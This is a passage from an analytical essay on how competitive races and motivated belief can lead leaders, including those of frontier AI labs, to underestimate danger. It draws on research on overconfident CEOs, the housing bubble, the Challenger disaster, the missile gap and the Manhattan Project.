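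*Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh, 2010) reached similar conclusions for a later period, 1993 to 2003. It found that firms with overconfident chief executives obtained more patents and citations for the same research spending. Their share prices were more volatile, but their sales, profitability and market value relative to assets were no lower. The advantage in innovation appeared only in innovative industries. *Manager Attribute and CEO Selection* finds that overconfident chief executives are disproportionately common in those industries, which is consistent with boards choosing them for this advantage or with such people preferring to work there.

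In Goel and Thakor's model, overconfidence offsets a chief executive's natural caution and so raises the firm's value, but only up to a point. The board fires chief executives whose overconfidence goes far beyond that point. Overconfident chief executives in the model also spend too little on gathering information. For an AI company, that could mean too little testing for dangerous capabilities, because a leader who already feels sure of the answer sees little value in checking it.

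A powerful board without technical knowledge may not improve an overconfident chief executive's decisions. In *When Do Firms Benefit from Overconfident CEOs?*, Kraft, Dickler and Withers (2023) found that overconfident chief executives achieved fewer breakthrough innovations under boards that had power but lacked expertise than under boards that had little of either. The study measured innovation, not safety, so it doesn't directly show how such boards affect decisions about safety.

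Patents and market value also don't measure harm to people who do not own shares. Research on banks gives a better idea of that harm. Ho and colleagues (2016) found that, before a financial crisis, banks with overconfident chief executives were more likely than others to loosen lending standards and increase their borrowing. During the crisis, these banks had more loan defaults and were more likely to fail. Loose lending and heavy borrowing had probably looked profitable until then, so a board judging these leaders on their results in 2006 would have had little reason to replace them.

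Hardly anyone's forecasts were wide enough to include the financial crisis. Boutros and colleagues found that none of the 280 finance chiefs in the early 2008 survey had given a range that included the next year's fall in share prices, which the paper puts at 47 percent. They add that it may be unfair to call this miscalibration, since the volatility was so hard to predict. But a bank that had kept its lending standards and borrowed less would have been safer even if its chief executive had been just as surprised.

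## How a stake in winning can lower the estimate of danger

The finance chiefs in Ben-David and colleagues' surveys were surprised by good years about as often as by bad ones, so their overprecision was probably not wishful thinking. Motivated beliefs shift in one direction, towards what is useful or comfortable to think. Someone who stands to gain from building a dangerous product would find it comfortable to think the product is safe enough. If competition lowers executives' estimates of risk, rather than only changing what they do, motivated belief seems the most likely way it does so.

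### The price of a comfortable belief

In 1982 the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens applied cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with their choices, to dangerous jobs. According to a summary by FEE, an American free-market think tank, they argued that workers take hazardous jobs for the higher pay, then persuade themselves that the jobs aren't hazardous, and so don't buy the safety equipment available to them.

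Suppose fear leaves a worker worse off by 40 in the first year, and in the second year new equipment would leave him better off by 30 after he had paid for it. If he talks himself out of the fear, he avoids the loss of 40 but misses the gain of 30, because he no longer sees a reason to buy the equipment. Denial leaves him better off by 10. If a law made everyone use the equipment, he would get the gain of 30 as well.

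Real workers recognize at least some of the danger in their jobs. *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* (Viscusi and O'Connor, 1984) cites earlier research by Viscusi in which workers in more dangerous industries saw more risk in their jobs, and those who saw risk earned extra pay for it. This doesn't refute Akerlof and Dickens, because a miner can know that mining is more dangerous than teaching and still underestimate the danger in his own mine. But miners also hear about accidents, which must make denial harder.

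A little optimism may do almost no harm. *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) assumes that people enjoy looking forward to a good future, and that their beliefs balance this pleasure against the harm from worse decisions. A small bias brings pleasure in proportion to its size but does very little harm, because a decision slightly off the best one is nearly as good.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the true chance of a disaster is 30 percent. Understating it by *b* percentage points brings a leader 10*b* units of comfort, but leads to bad decisions that do *b*<sup>2</sup> units of harm. If the leader bears all the harm, the net benefit is 10*b* − *b*<sup>2</sup>, which is highest when *b* is 5, so the leader believes the chance is 25 percent. If outsiders bear four-fifths of the harm, the leader's net benefit is 10*b* − *b*<sup>2</sup>/5, which is highest when *b* is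 25, so the leader believes the chance is 5 percent. Nobody does this sum consciously, but the theory gives a reason to expect more self-deception about harm that falls on other people.

Competition can further reduce what a leader loses by underestimating the danger. A leader who would go fast in the two-firm game regardless of the danger gains nothing from a correct estimate, and so has reason to let it drift down. The low estimate would then be a result of racing, but an outsider could easily mistake it for the cause.

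### When denial spreads

*Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models people who are tempted by denial and depend on one another. They work on a joint project and all see the same news about it, good or bad. When the news is bad, each person can accept it and stop working, or push it out of mind and carry on.

In an example that fits his equations, the news is good nine times in ten, but this time it is bad. If everyone works, each member gains 10 when the project is sound and loses 10 when it is not. A fifth of that result depends on the member's own work, which costs 1, and the rest depends on the others' work. While they wait for the result, members also feel a quarter of the gain or loss they expect.

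| | The others accept the news | The others deny it |
|---|---|---|
| Member accepts the news | 0 | −10 |
| Member denies the news | −0.5 | −9 |

Among realists, a lone denier loses 1 in effort and 2 from the results of the work, but gains 2.5 from false hope. This is a net loss of 0.5, so it is better to face the facts. Among deniers, a realist loses 8 from the others' work and another 2 from dreading that loss, for a total of 10. A denier loses 10 and wastes 1 on work, but gets 2 of enjoyment from expecting a gain of 8, for a net loss of 9. Denial is less painful here only because the others have made the truth worse.

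Bénabou calls this mutually assured delusion. It occurs only when the others' optimism does harm. If a project is still worth pursuing after bad news, optimistic colleagues make the facts easier to bear, so one person's denial makes others less prone to it. He expects collective denial mostly in ventures with new, complex technology that is usually profitable but has a small chance of disaster, and among people who cannot easily leave. Frontier labs fit that description rather well, although his own examples are firms such as Enron and Citigroup. He also finds that beliefs spread from managers to workers, because managers affect their workers' futures more than workers affect theirs. A chief executive's comforting estimate of the danger could therefore become the whole company's.

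In the model, more alarming news can shock a group out of denial, but it can also push a realistic group into denial when members' fates are closely tied.

In Bénabou's model, denial spreads because one party's blindness hurts another. Rival labs don't share a project, but a lab that races without seeing the danger does hurt the others, so denial might spread between their leaders even while each hopes the other fails. Bénabou didn't extend his model this far, and he says that even for single firms there was no formal study of motivated thinking, only case studies and official inquiries.

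### People who were given a side

Researchers can assign a stake at random, so that any optimism they find can't be explained by optimists having chosen the stake. In 1993 George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and colleagues had 160 people argue for either the plaintiff or the defendant in a fictitious trial. Those arguing for the plaintiff predicted that the judge would award $14,527 more than those arguing for the defendant predicted, and the two sides differed even more over what settlement would be fair.

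A second experiment varied when 94 people learned which side they were on. Those who found out before reading the case disagreed more about what the judge would do than those who found out afterwards, even though accurate answers earned money. The stake seems to work partly by changing how people read the evidence. By that logic, someone who studied the dangers of AI before having a company to defend is better placed to judge them than someone who read the same arguments while running one. A later replication found about half the original effect, which is still sizeable.

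In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied the question at four international debating competitions, where the rules assign sides at random and give speakers 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debates, 473 debaters from 58 countries answered factual questions related to the motion. One question was whether more than 35 percent of British survey respondents thought the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free zone, had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. On average, debaters were 7 percentage points more confident than their opponents in facts that suited their own side. They were also 6 points more confident than their opponents that their side would win most of the debates in other rooms, where their own speaking skill could not affect the result.

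Hearing the opposing case for an hour barely helped. The gap in factual beliefs narrowed to 5 points, and the gap in confidence was about 8. Raising the prize for an accurate answer from 5 euros to 50 had no clear effect. Schwardmann and colleagues found that experienced debaters were about half as biased about facts as the rest, but just as confident in whichever side they drew. Perhaps experience reduces bias most on questions whose answers people can look up.

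These changes in belief are real but small. Neutral adjudicators' answers fell about halfway between the two sides, so each side had moved roughly 3.5 points. The same proportional change in the odds would lower an estimate of 4 percent to about 3.5 percent. In the original example of the rule for going fast, the leader's choice changed only when the estimate fell below 1 percent. Ten years of running a company may shift beliefs much more than 15 minutes of preparation, or the effect may level off early. The experiments provide much stronger evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size in an executive.

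Having to persuade others seems to be part of the cause. Imperfect Cognitions' *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020) describes an earlier experiment in which people became more confident about their own test results when they learned they could earn money by convincing others, and this confidence made them more convincing. Schwardmann and colleagues also cite Chen and Gesche's experiment with 99 people who gave financial advice. A commission for recommending one asset raised the share who later picked it for themselves by 17 percentage points.

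Frontier labs compete for investors and researchers, so their leaders spend a lot of time persuading people. A company may raise money by presenting itself as the careful one in a dangerous industry, rather than by claiming that AI is safe. Its leader would then have a reason to believe in the danger and in the company's special ability to handle it.

### What bankers did with their own money

*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) studies people who, unlike debaters, could lose a great deal from a wrong belief. It examines the personal home purchases of 400 mid-level managers in mortgage securitisation, the business of bundling home loans into securities. If these managers knew that a crash was coming and sold the securities anyway, they should at least have been careful with their own houses. The paper compares them with 400 share analysts who did not cover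 housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property.

| Transactions per 100 homeowners | Securitisation managers | Share analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second home or move to a dearer one, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Second home or move to a dearer one, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Second home or move to a dearer one, 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Home sold without a replacement, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |

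The managers bought more than the others in every year of the bubble, but after adjustment for age and for owning several homes, only the 2005 difference from the analysts was clearly more than chance. The typical loan was about 80 percent of the price in all three groups, so the managers were leaving no more of the risk with their lenders than the others did. After adjustment for age, the managers' property portfolios returned 4.5 percentage points less than the analysts' from 2000 to 2010.

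This is good evidence against the idea that the average manager saw the crash coming and kept quiet. It is harder to tell whether the stake caused managers to miss it. Managers at firms that sold the securities did worse when trading their own homes than managers at firms that bought them, as one would expect if their beliefs were motivated. But people who already believed in housing may have chosen to work at the selling firms. The managers' incomes had also risen by more than a third in the boom, and some may simply have wanted a bigger house. Cheng and colleagues add that they could not observe whether anyone had hedged by other means, and that even a rational person with the same information might have missed the bubble.

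An earlier draft by Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) included property lawyers, who did better with their own homes than the securitisation managers did. People who knew the market but had no securitisation bonus could evidently do better, although property lawyers also benefit from a housing boom.

A study by Foote and colleagues, which Bénabou cites, bears more directly on estimates of danger. The banks that issued mortgage securities had kept many of them. Their analysts understood fairly well how badly the securities would do if house prices fell, but they gave such a fall a very low probability, even after prices had begun to drop across the country. An executive who can describe an AI catastrophe in detail could likewise be underestimating its probability.

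### Prince and the music

In July 2007 Charles Prince, the head of Citigroup, told the *Financial Times* that things would get complicated when the music stopped, but that while it was playing "you've got to get up and dance." He seems at first to be an executive who saw the danger but took the risk anyway, and people have quoted the line ever since as a confession that bankers knew.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC) questioned Prince about his remark three years later. In the transcript, FCIC's *Charles Prince* (2010), he explained that he had meant loans to private equity firms for company buyouts, whose terms had become very poor for the banks. He said he had believed then, and still believed, that no single bank could stop making these loans, and that his lawyers would have warned him of jail if he had proposed to other banks that they all stop together. He also confirmed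 a story from the memoirs of Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary. At a dinner in June 2007, a few weeks before the remark, Prince had asked whether regulators could order the banks not to take such risks.

On buyout loans, Prince was much like Schelling's hockey player, who knew the danger and wanted a rule. This was not true of mortgages, which did the damage. According to Time, he said in the same newspaper interview that there was too much money available for trouble in subprime mortgages to end the boom. He told the FCIC that nobody had raised concerns with him about Citigroup's own mortgage-based securities until September 2007, and that he was not sure he had understood how that business worked. HousingWire's *Former Citi execs did not see wave subprime fallout coming* reported that he apologised at a public hearing that his management team "could not see" the collapse coming.

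Both accounts are convenient for a man explaining a disaster, since in one he blames competition and in the other he says he didn't know. The dinner question deserves more weight, because Paulson remembered it too. Even so, a banker would find it useful to believe that one bank could not have stopped, because then nobody has to ask what the bank would have lost by stopping.

Prince's daily reports suggest a more ordinary reason for missing the danger. He had very precise feedback about whether Citigroup was winning and hardly any about what might destroy it. FCIC exhibits show that he received the markets business's revenue figures every day, set against a forecast, and he said that he certainly read them. On 2 August 2007 the business was $162 million short of its forecast. He complained about the number by email, but told the FCIC that he had not taken it as a sign of a coming calamity.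 The first half of the year had been the best in the company's history.

### Near misses

Feedback about danger can also mislead. A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but did not, and people can read it either as a warning or as proof that the system works. A simple calculation supports reading it as a warning. Suppose an engineer thinks a rocket design is equally likely to be sound, losing one flight in 100,000, or fragile, losing one in 100. Suppose also that a sound rocket returns damaged from 3 percent of flights and a fragile one from 30 percent. A single damaged but safe return should raise the engineer's probability that the design is fragile from 50 to 91 percent. A manager who starts at the same 50 percent but ignores the damage and counts the flight as a success will lower that probability slightly, to 49.7 percent.

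In experiments that Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published in 2008, participants judged the leader of a space mission that had escaped failure by luck much as they judged the leader of a successful one. In a simulation, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather. Those who knew the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to take the risk, even though everyone had the same information about the odds. The safe outcomes seem to have made an unchanged probability feel less dangerous, an effect somewhere between a lower estimate of the danger and a higher tolerance for it. In later work with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that near misses made people more careful when the details showed how close disaster had come.

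None of this required a rival. People who have taken a risk and escaped harm may relax even if they have nothing to gain from relaxing, so a fall in an executive's estimate of danger after several lucky escapes would not prove motivated belief.

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Earlier flights had damaged the rubber seals in those joints. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, came to accept the damage as normal, flight by flight, a process she calls the normalisation of deviance. In her account, people mostly followed the rules and did not knowingly risk lives to keep to a schedule. The engineers who worked on the seals also took part in accepting the damage.

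On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers advised waiting because of the cold. NASA officials objected, and the company's managers overruled their engineers. The pressure changed the decision, but the engineers still opposed launching.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the *Challenger* accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among management. At management's rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost three centuries and expected to lose only one. The 24 safe flights before *Challenger* could not justify such confidence, since they would have lowered the probability that the engineer in the example gave to a fragile design only from 50 to 44 percent. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135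 flights. The chance of losing at least two in that many flights was 39 percent at the engineers' rate and about one in a million at management's.

Rank cannot explain all of the difference, because engineers at different organisations also disagreed. Feynman also collected estimates for the shuttle's main engines. An independent engineer put the chance of failure at 1 or 2 in 100, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre at 1 in 300, and engineers at the company that made the engines at 1 in 10,000. Management again said 1 in 100,000. The manufacturer's engineers had at least as much technical knowledge as the independent engineer, and a stronger motive to trust the product. This pattern fits motivated belief, but it comes from a handful of people, who may have meant different things by "failure".

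Schedule and competition are weaker explanations. NASA had promised more flights than it could easily manage, and it was competing with Europe's Ariane rocket to launch satellites. Those pressures may explain why managers wanted to launch on a cold morning, but they don't explain a thousandfold disagreement about the risk, and nobody recorded the same managers' estimates from a time with less pressure. Feynman suggested either that NASA exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect its funding, or that its managers sincerely believed the figure because they hardly communicated with their engineers. He also quoted a NASA document that called the chance of success on a crewed flight "necessarily very close" to 1, and asked whether this meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

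### Which estimate a race would move

An unprecedented catastrophe gives people no results to learn from, so beliefs about it should be especially easy to distort. Even regular results don't always correct people's beliefs. Bénabou cites a study by Choi and Lou in which mutual fund managers traded more boldly after a good year but did not become measurably more cautious after a bad one. These managers had careers at stake and saw their results every year. But Choi and Lou had to infer the managers' confidence from their trades, just as Cheng and colleagues inferred beliefs from home transactions. In the experiments that asked people about their beliefs directly, participants had very little at stake.

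Competition may lower a leader's estimate of how much their own company's speed adds to the total risk, even if it doesn't lower the total they quote in interviews. Believing that their company adds little lets the leader continue without guilt, and events will rarely disprove that belief.

Leaders may have been inclined to see little danger before they had any rivals. *Making Sense of the Death Race* suggests that the leading labs are run by the kind of people who could convince themselves that building a superintelligence would be all right, and that those who thought it might be really difficult to control did not found OpenAI. It also points out that some engineers now say they must build the technology before China does, a reason OpenAI's founders did not give at the start. A justification given after the decision looks like motivated belief, but it could also be a sensible response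 to a rival that has since become stronger.

Researchers could test whether working at a frontier lab makes people less worried or whether less worried people take the jobs. They could ask AI specialists to estimate the danger before joining a lab and again two years later, and put the same questions to people who had turned down similar jobs. If only those who joined became less worried, the likely cause would be their stake in winning or something else about working there. Researchers could attribute the change to competition only if worry also fell further at labs whose rivals were catching up.

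## Arms races and misjudged rivals

A rival that only seems to be catching up puts as much pressure on a leader as one that is. Companies seldom open their files, so outsiders can rarely compare what an executive believed about a competitor with what the competitor was doing. Governments eventually open theirs, and historians of the nuclear arms race have found that people with every reason to judge their rivals correctly still badly misjudged them.

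### How arming for safety alarms others

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes how even states that want only to be safe can threaten one another, because many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. The navy that Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open, for example, could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany began building a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks this was half right. Germany did mean its fleet for use against Britain, but the British often overlooked how vulnerable German colonies and trade were to their own navy.

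Two mistakes, which Jervis calls failures of empathy, make the dilemma worse. Leaders don't see that their own weapons frighten others, so they also don't see that others may be arming out of fear. Each mistake reinforces the other. If a government assumes that its rival knows it to be harmless, it will take the rival's objections as proof of bad intentions. In 1949, for example, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with a senator that no nation had cause to fear the new NATO treaty unless it was planning aggression.

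The opposite mistake can also be disastrous. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War.

Jervis gives two reasons why one government may arm more readily than another. It may be willing to give up more for a little extra safety, or it may see more threat in the same neighbour. The first is a preference, much like risk tolerance, and the second is a belief, much like the risk estimate. France differed from Britain in both ways after the First World War, which is why its policy towards Germany was harsher.

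Leaders can also overlook an option. In 1903 a British army officer considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, Britain would spend a lot of money just to keep its existing position, but that was still better than letting Russia build alone, so he favoured building. Jervis points out that the officer never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

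### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and then used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans became convinced their country was falling behind in missiles. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, Air Force intelligence predicted late that year that the Soviet Union would have 500 ICBMs by 1960, while the CIA predicted 100. A CIA memorandum (1959) records another of the agency's forecasts, that the Soviet Union would have 500 by 1961 or 1962 at the latest.

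The table gives later estimates of the number of Soviet ICBMs ready on launchers. The 1960 forecasts come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a top-secret memorandum, and the later figures from the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

| Who estimated, and when | 1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
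| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Agencies jointly, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force, dissenting, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

Day's *Of myths and missiles* puts the true number of Soviet ICBMs in 1961 at four. The CIA's forecast for that year was nearly 40 times too high, and even the Army and Navy overestimated by a factor of 12. The United States put its first ICBM into service in September 1959, a few months before the Soviet Union did, and never had fewer ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the supposed missile gap.

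The agencies had very little evidence. The Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* records that in August 1960 they had not positively identified any operational launch site away from the Soviet test range. They reasoned partly from what Soviet planners would probably want and what Soviet factories could probably make. The Army's intelligence chief objected that the failure to find sites was itself evidence, and that dismissing this evidence led to "unrealistic over-estimation." A working group of analysts had reported in April that the test range was the only operational site, according to a history published by the Department of Defense, but the August forecasts remained high.

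A rough calculation supports the Army. The agencies later assumed eight launchers per missile complex, so 150 launchers would need about 19 complexes. If these were scattered at random and a search covered a fifth of the likely territory, the chance of missing all 19 would be 0.8<sup>19</sup>, or 1.4 percent. Real sites are not scattered at random, and some might have been hard to recognise, but the estimates should have come down sooner as the search kept finding nothing.

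Public forecasts were also flawed because, until January 1960, the Defense Department told Congress how many missiles the Soviet Union could build rather than how many it probably would. Comparing a rival's greatest possible effort with one's own actual plans makes almost any rival appear to be ahead.

In September 1961 the analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe, and the new evidence had barely changed that figure. Their large overestimate was of the missiles that could hit America, which they had the least information about and their employers cared about most.

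Several parties gained from the overestimate. It strengthened the Air Force's case for money and gave John F. Kennedy a way to attack the Republican administration in the 1960 election. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and told his son that what mattered was making Americans believe in Soviet power. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they had a motive to estimate low. Their estimates were the lowest and also the closest to the truth, which shows that an estimate can serve the interests of the people who make it and still be accurate.

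Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the Air Force had misinterpreted the data without meaning to mislead anyone. If he was right, the error was sincere, though probably motivated. Social pressure may have kept it from being challenged. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, told The Real News that his colleagues took the missile gap for granted and looked down on President Eisenhower, who did not believe in it.

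By the time the belief was corrected, it had already affected conduct, and the United States kept building missiles. In his *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967), McNamara said the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had more accurate information about Soviet plans.

### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, began as a race against Germany. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who joined it from Britain, wanted the Allies to have a bomb so that Hitler would not dare to use one. But Germany had mostly given up by 1942, just as the American project was becoming a huge industrial effort. According to FAS, an organisation that atomic scientists founded after the war, British scientists learned in the summer of 1943 that the Germans would not get a bomb. The British scientists apparently did not try very hard to alert their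 American colleagues, and the Americans did not accept what they heard.

Rotblat came to doubt the German threat soon after reaching the Los Alamos laboratory in early 1944. He could see how enormous an effort the bomb required, and that Germany was losing the war. He kept working because he could not rule out that the Germans had found a shortcut. Nobody can easily prove that a secret shortcut does not exist, and when the possible loss is large enough, even a remote chance that the rival is ahead can keep a race going.

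By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany had no serious bomb project. *Rotblat Account* describes how Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Most of his colleagues stayed, and they gave him various reasons. Many wanted to find out whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. The majority, in his view, had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

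Rotblat first published his account of leaving the project in 1985. But Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, thinks he was partly pushed out. Rotblat had refused to take British or American nationality, and a quarrel over French scientists had given the head of the British team a reason to remove people who were not British. In a comment on Wellerstein's article, the historian Stan Norris adds that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, tried to limit how many scientists learned the truth about Germany, so that they would keep working.

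Few scientists left when their estimate of the rival changed and the original reason for the race disappeared, because by then they had other reasons to finish. An AI company that began racing out of fear of one competitor could also have other reasons to continue once that fear was gone.

### Could the bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The same scientists also examined whether their work might destroy the world. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* prints a 1991 interview about this with the physicist Hans Bethe. In 1942, Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley, including Bethe, whether an atomic explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release enough energy to spread the reaction. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run Los Alamos, was alarmed enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe did a calculation and found the idea incredibly unlikely. Teller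 later had Emil Konopinski study the problem in more detail.

A fusion reaction could spread through the air only if it heated the air faster than hot electrons lost energy as radiation. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a Los Alamos report in 1946, a year after the first test. Wherever they were unsure of a quantity, they chose the most dangerous plausible value. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, though the ratio fell to about 1.6 at more than 100 billion degrees. No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to anything near that temperature. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

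In 1959, after talking to Compton, the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Bethe's reply to a scientist who repeated the figure in 1975. Bethe wrote that ignition was "simply impossible," not a matter of probabilities. He thought Buck had misunderstood Compton, who had never seen the calculations. Horgan's article gives a different figure, one in three million.

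The number is therefore poor evidence about the physics, but if Buck reported Compton correctly, it is better evidence of Compton's risk tolerance. He told her it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity, so at some level of danger he would rather have lost the race. That level, three in a million, was low, though perhaps not as low as it sounds, because with about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 it amounts to an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, without counting future generations.

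This episode is evidence that a race does not always stop people from examining catastrophic danger. Teller raised the worry, his superiors took it seriously, and calculations done much later at another weapons laboratory confirmed the answer. But the check was unusually easy. It needed only a few physicists, involved well-understood forces, and did not delay the bomb. The physicists would also have died along with everyone else if they had been wrong. The check still did not completely reassure everyone. James Conant, one of the project's leaders, saw the flash of the first test and thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire.

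Nobody can do a similar calculation for losing control of an AI system, because nobody knows what the equivalents of heating and radiation would be. The Los Alamos scientists also faced a danger they could not calculate. Niels Bohr was already telling Rotblat that he feared a nuclear arms race between East and West, but this fear did not delay the work.

### What each side thinks the other wants

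A leader can also misjudge what a rival wants. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1985) surveyed US senators and a group of stand-ins for the Soviet political elite. Game theorists had usually treated the nuclear arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, like the two-firm game, but Plous thought a "perceptual dilemma" fitted better. In a perceptual dilemma, each side most wants both to disarm and most fears disarming alone. Each side arms because it believes the other most wants to be the only one armed.

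Escaping a race can require a lot of trust. In the stag-hunt version of the two-firm game, where both firms prefer mutual caution, a leader should be careful only if at least 75 percent sure that the rival will be too. Two leaders who each put that chance at 60 percent will race, although neither wants to. Better information about each other's intentions could stop them, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would make no difference.

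Plous's evidence bears directly on beliefs, which is rare in this field, but it has obvious weaknesses. Senators may say they prefer disarmament because it sounds better than seeking an advantage, and the stand-ins' answers cannot show what Soviet leaders privately wanted.

Overconfidence adds to the danger. Dominic Johnson and colleagues (2006) had 200 volunteers play national leaders in a computer war game, according to a New Scientist report reposted on Daily Kos. Before playing, the volunteers predicted how they would rank among the 200. Those who later started wars predicted 60th place on average, and those who avoided war predicted 75th. Accurate predictions would have averaged about 100th, so both groups overestimated themselves, and the players who expected to do best tended to do worst. But the difference between the groups was modest, and the researchers did not assign confidence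 at random, so some other trait may have caused both the confidence and the attacks.

Using a computer model of warring states, *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) found that overconfidence can be an advantage, for instance by making a state more ambitious and persistent. If so, a long competition could select overconfident leaders, as promotion contests can.

In *Why Hawks Win* (2007), Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon argued that nearly all the biases psychologists have documented make the case for aggression sound stronger than it is. People attribute an opponent's hostile acts to character and their own to circumstances. They think less of a proposal when they hear it came from the other side. They also gamble to avoid a certain loss. Most people prefer a 90 percent chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $890, even though the gamble loses $900 on average.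 Only this last bias is about tolerance for risk, since the other two distort beliefs about the opponent.

Kahneman and Renshon did not say that hawks are always wrong, and a list of biases cannot show that any particular decision to arm was a mistake. The political scientist Charles Glaser had already argued in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that states seeking only security can have rational reasons to compete. A government that cannot tell whether its neighbour is frightened or greedy may be right to arm, even if the neighbour turns out to have been frightened. By this standard, building the atomic bomb was probably a reasonable response to what the Allies knew in 1942, although their fear was largely mistaken. The Air Force's estimate of 50 launchers in September 1961 is harder to defend, because much better evidence was available by then.

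The biases may also not operate the same way in everyone. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a series of online experiments in which people considered using nuclear weapons in an imaginary war with Iran. It concludes that there is no general human approach to that decision, and that much depends on the context and the individual. An executive's reaction to a rival may be just as hard to predict from a list of biases.

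### How far behind is China?

The pressure a company feels depends on where its leader thinks the rival is. Suppose the contestant from the tournament example is one unit ahead with one round left, but thinks they are one unit behind. The contestant will choose the bold option, which reduces their chance of winning from 84 percent to 69 percent. The United States was in roughly this position in 1960, when it led in missiles but many of its leaders thought it was behind.

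AI companies have a similar argument about China. Amodei holds that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, calculated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Under Amodei's rule, a four-month lead would allow a pause long enough for one round of testing, while a 14-month lead would allow more than a year of safety research. Overestimating the lead would let Chinese projects overtake, and underestimating it would waste time that could have been used to make the systems safe.

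Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but doubts that a single number can describe the lead in AI. One country may have the best model for hard mathematics while the other has more AI at work in its factories, vehicles and hospitals. Military strength also depends on minerals, energy, engineers and the capacity to build drones in large numbers. He wants to know what one side could do to the other that it could not do before. A seven-month gap on a set of tests does not show this, just as a count of possible missiles did not show whether Americans were in danger.

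The people who estimate China's lag often have a stake in the result, as the Air Force did. A short estimate helps an American company that wants lighter rules or more government support, and Chinese developers have the same reason Khrushchev had to look stronger than they are. Exaggerating the American lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Americans who regard a large lead as a safety margin would then be making the first of Jervis's two mistakes.

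The comparison between missiles and AI is weak in some respects. Companies sell their models, so a competitor can test a new one on the day it comes out, whereas American analysts spent years searching for Soviet launchers. Researchers also move between labs, bringing a good idea of what their former employer can do. Leaders of frontier labs should therefore make smaller mistakes about one another than governments made about missiles. They can still misjudge a rival's unreleased models, which matter most in a race, and rumours about those models are hard to check.

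A missile is useful mainly in relation to the other side's missiles, but a company can profit from a second-best model, so being behind should frighten an executive less than it frightens a general. Yet profit also gives a company a reason to keep building even if it stops fearing its rivals, much as the scientists at Los Alamos had other reasons to finish the bomb.

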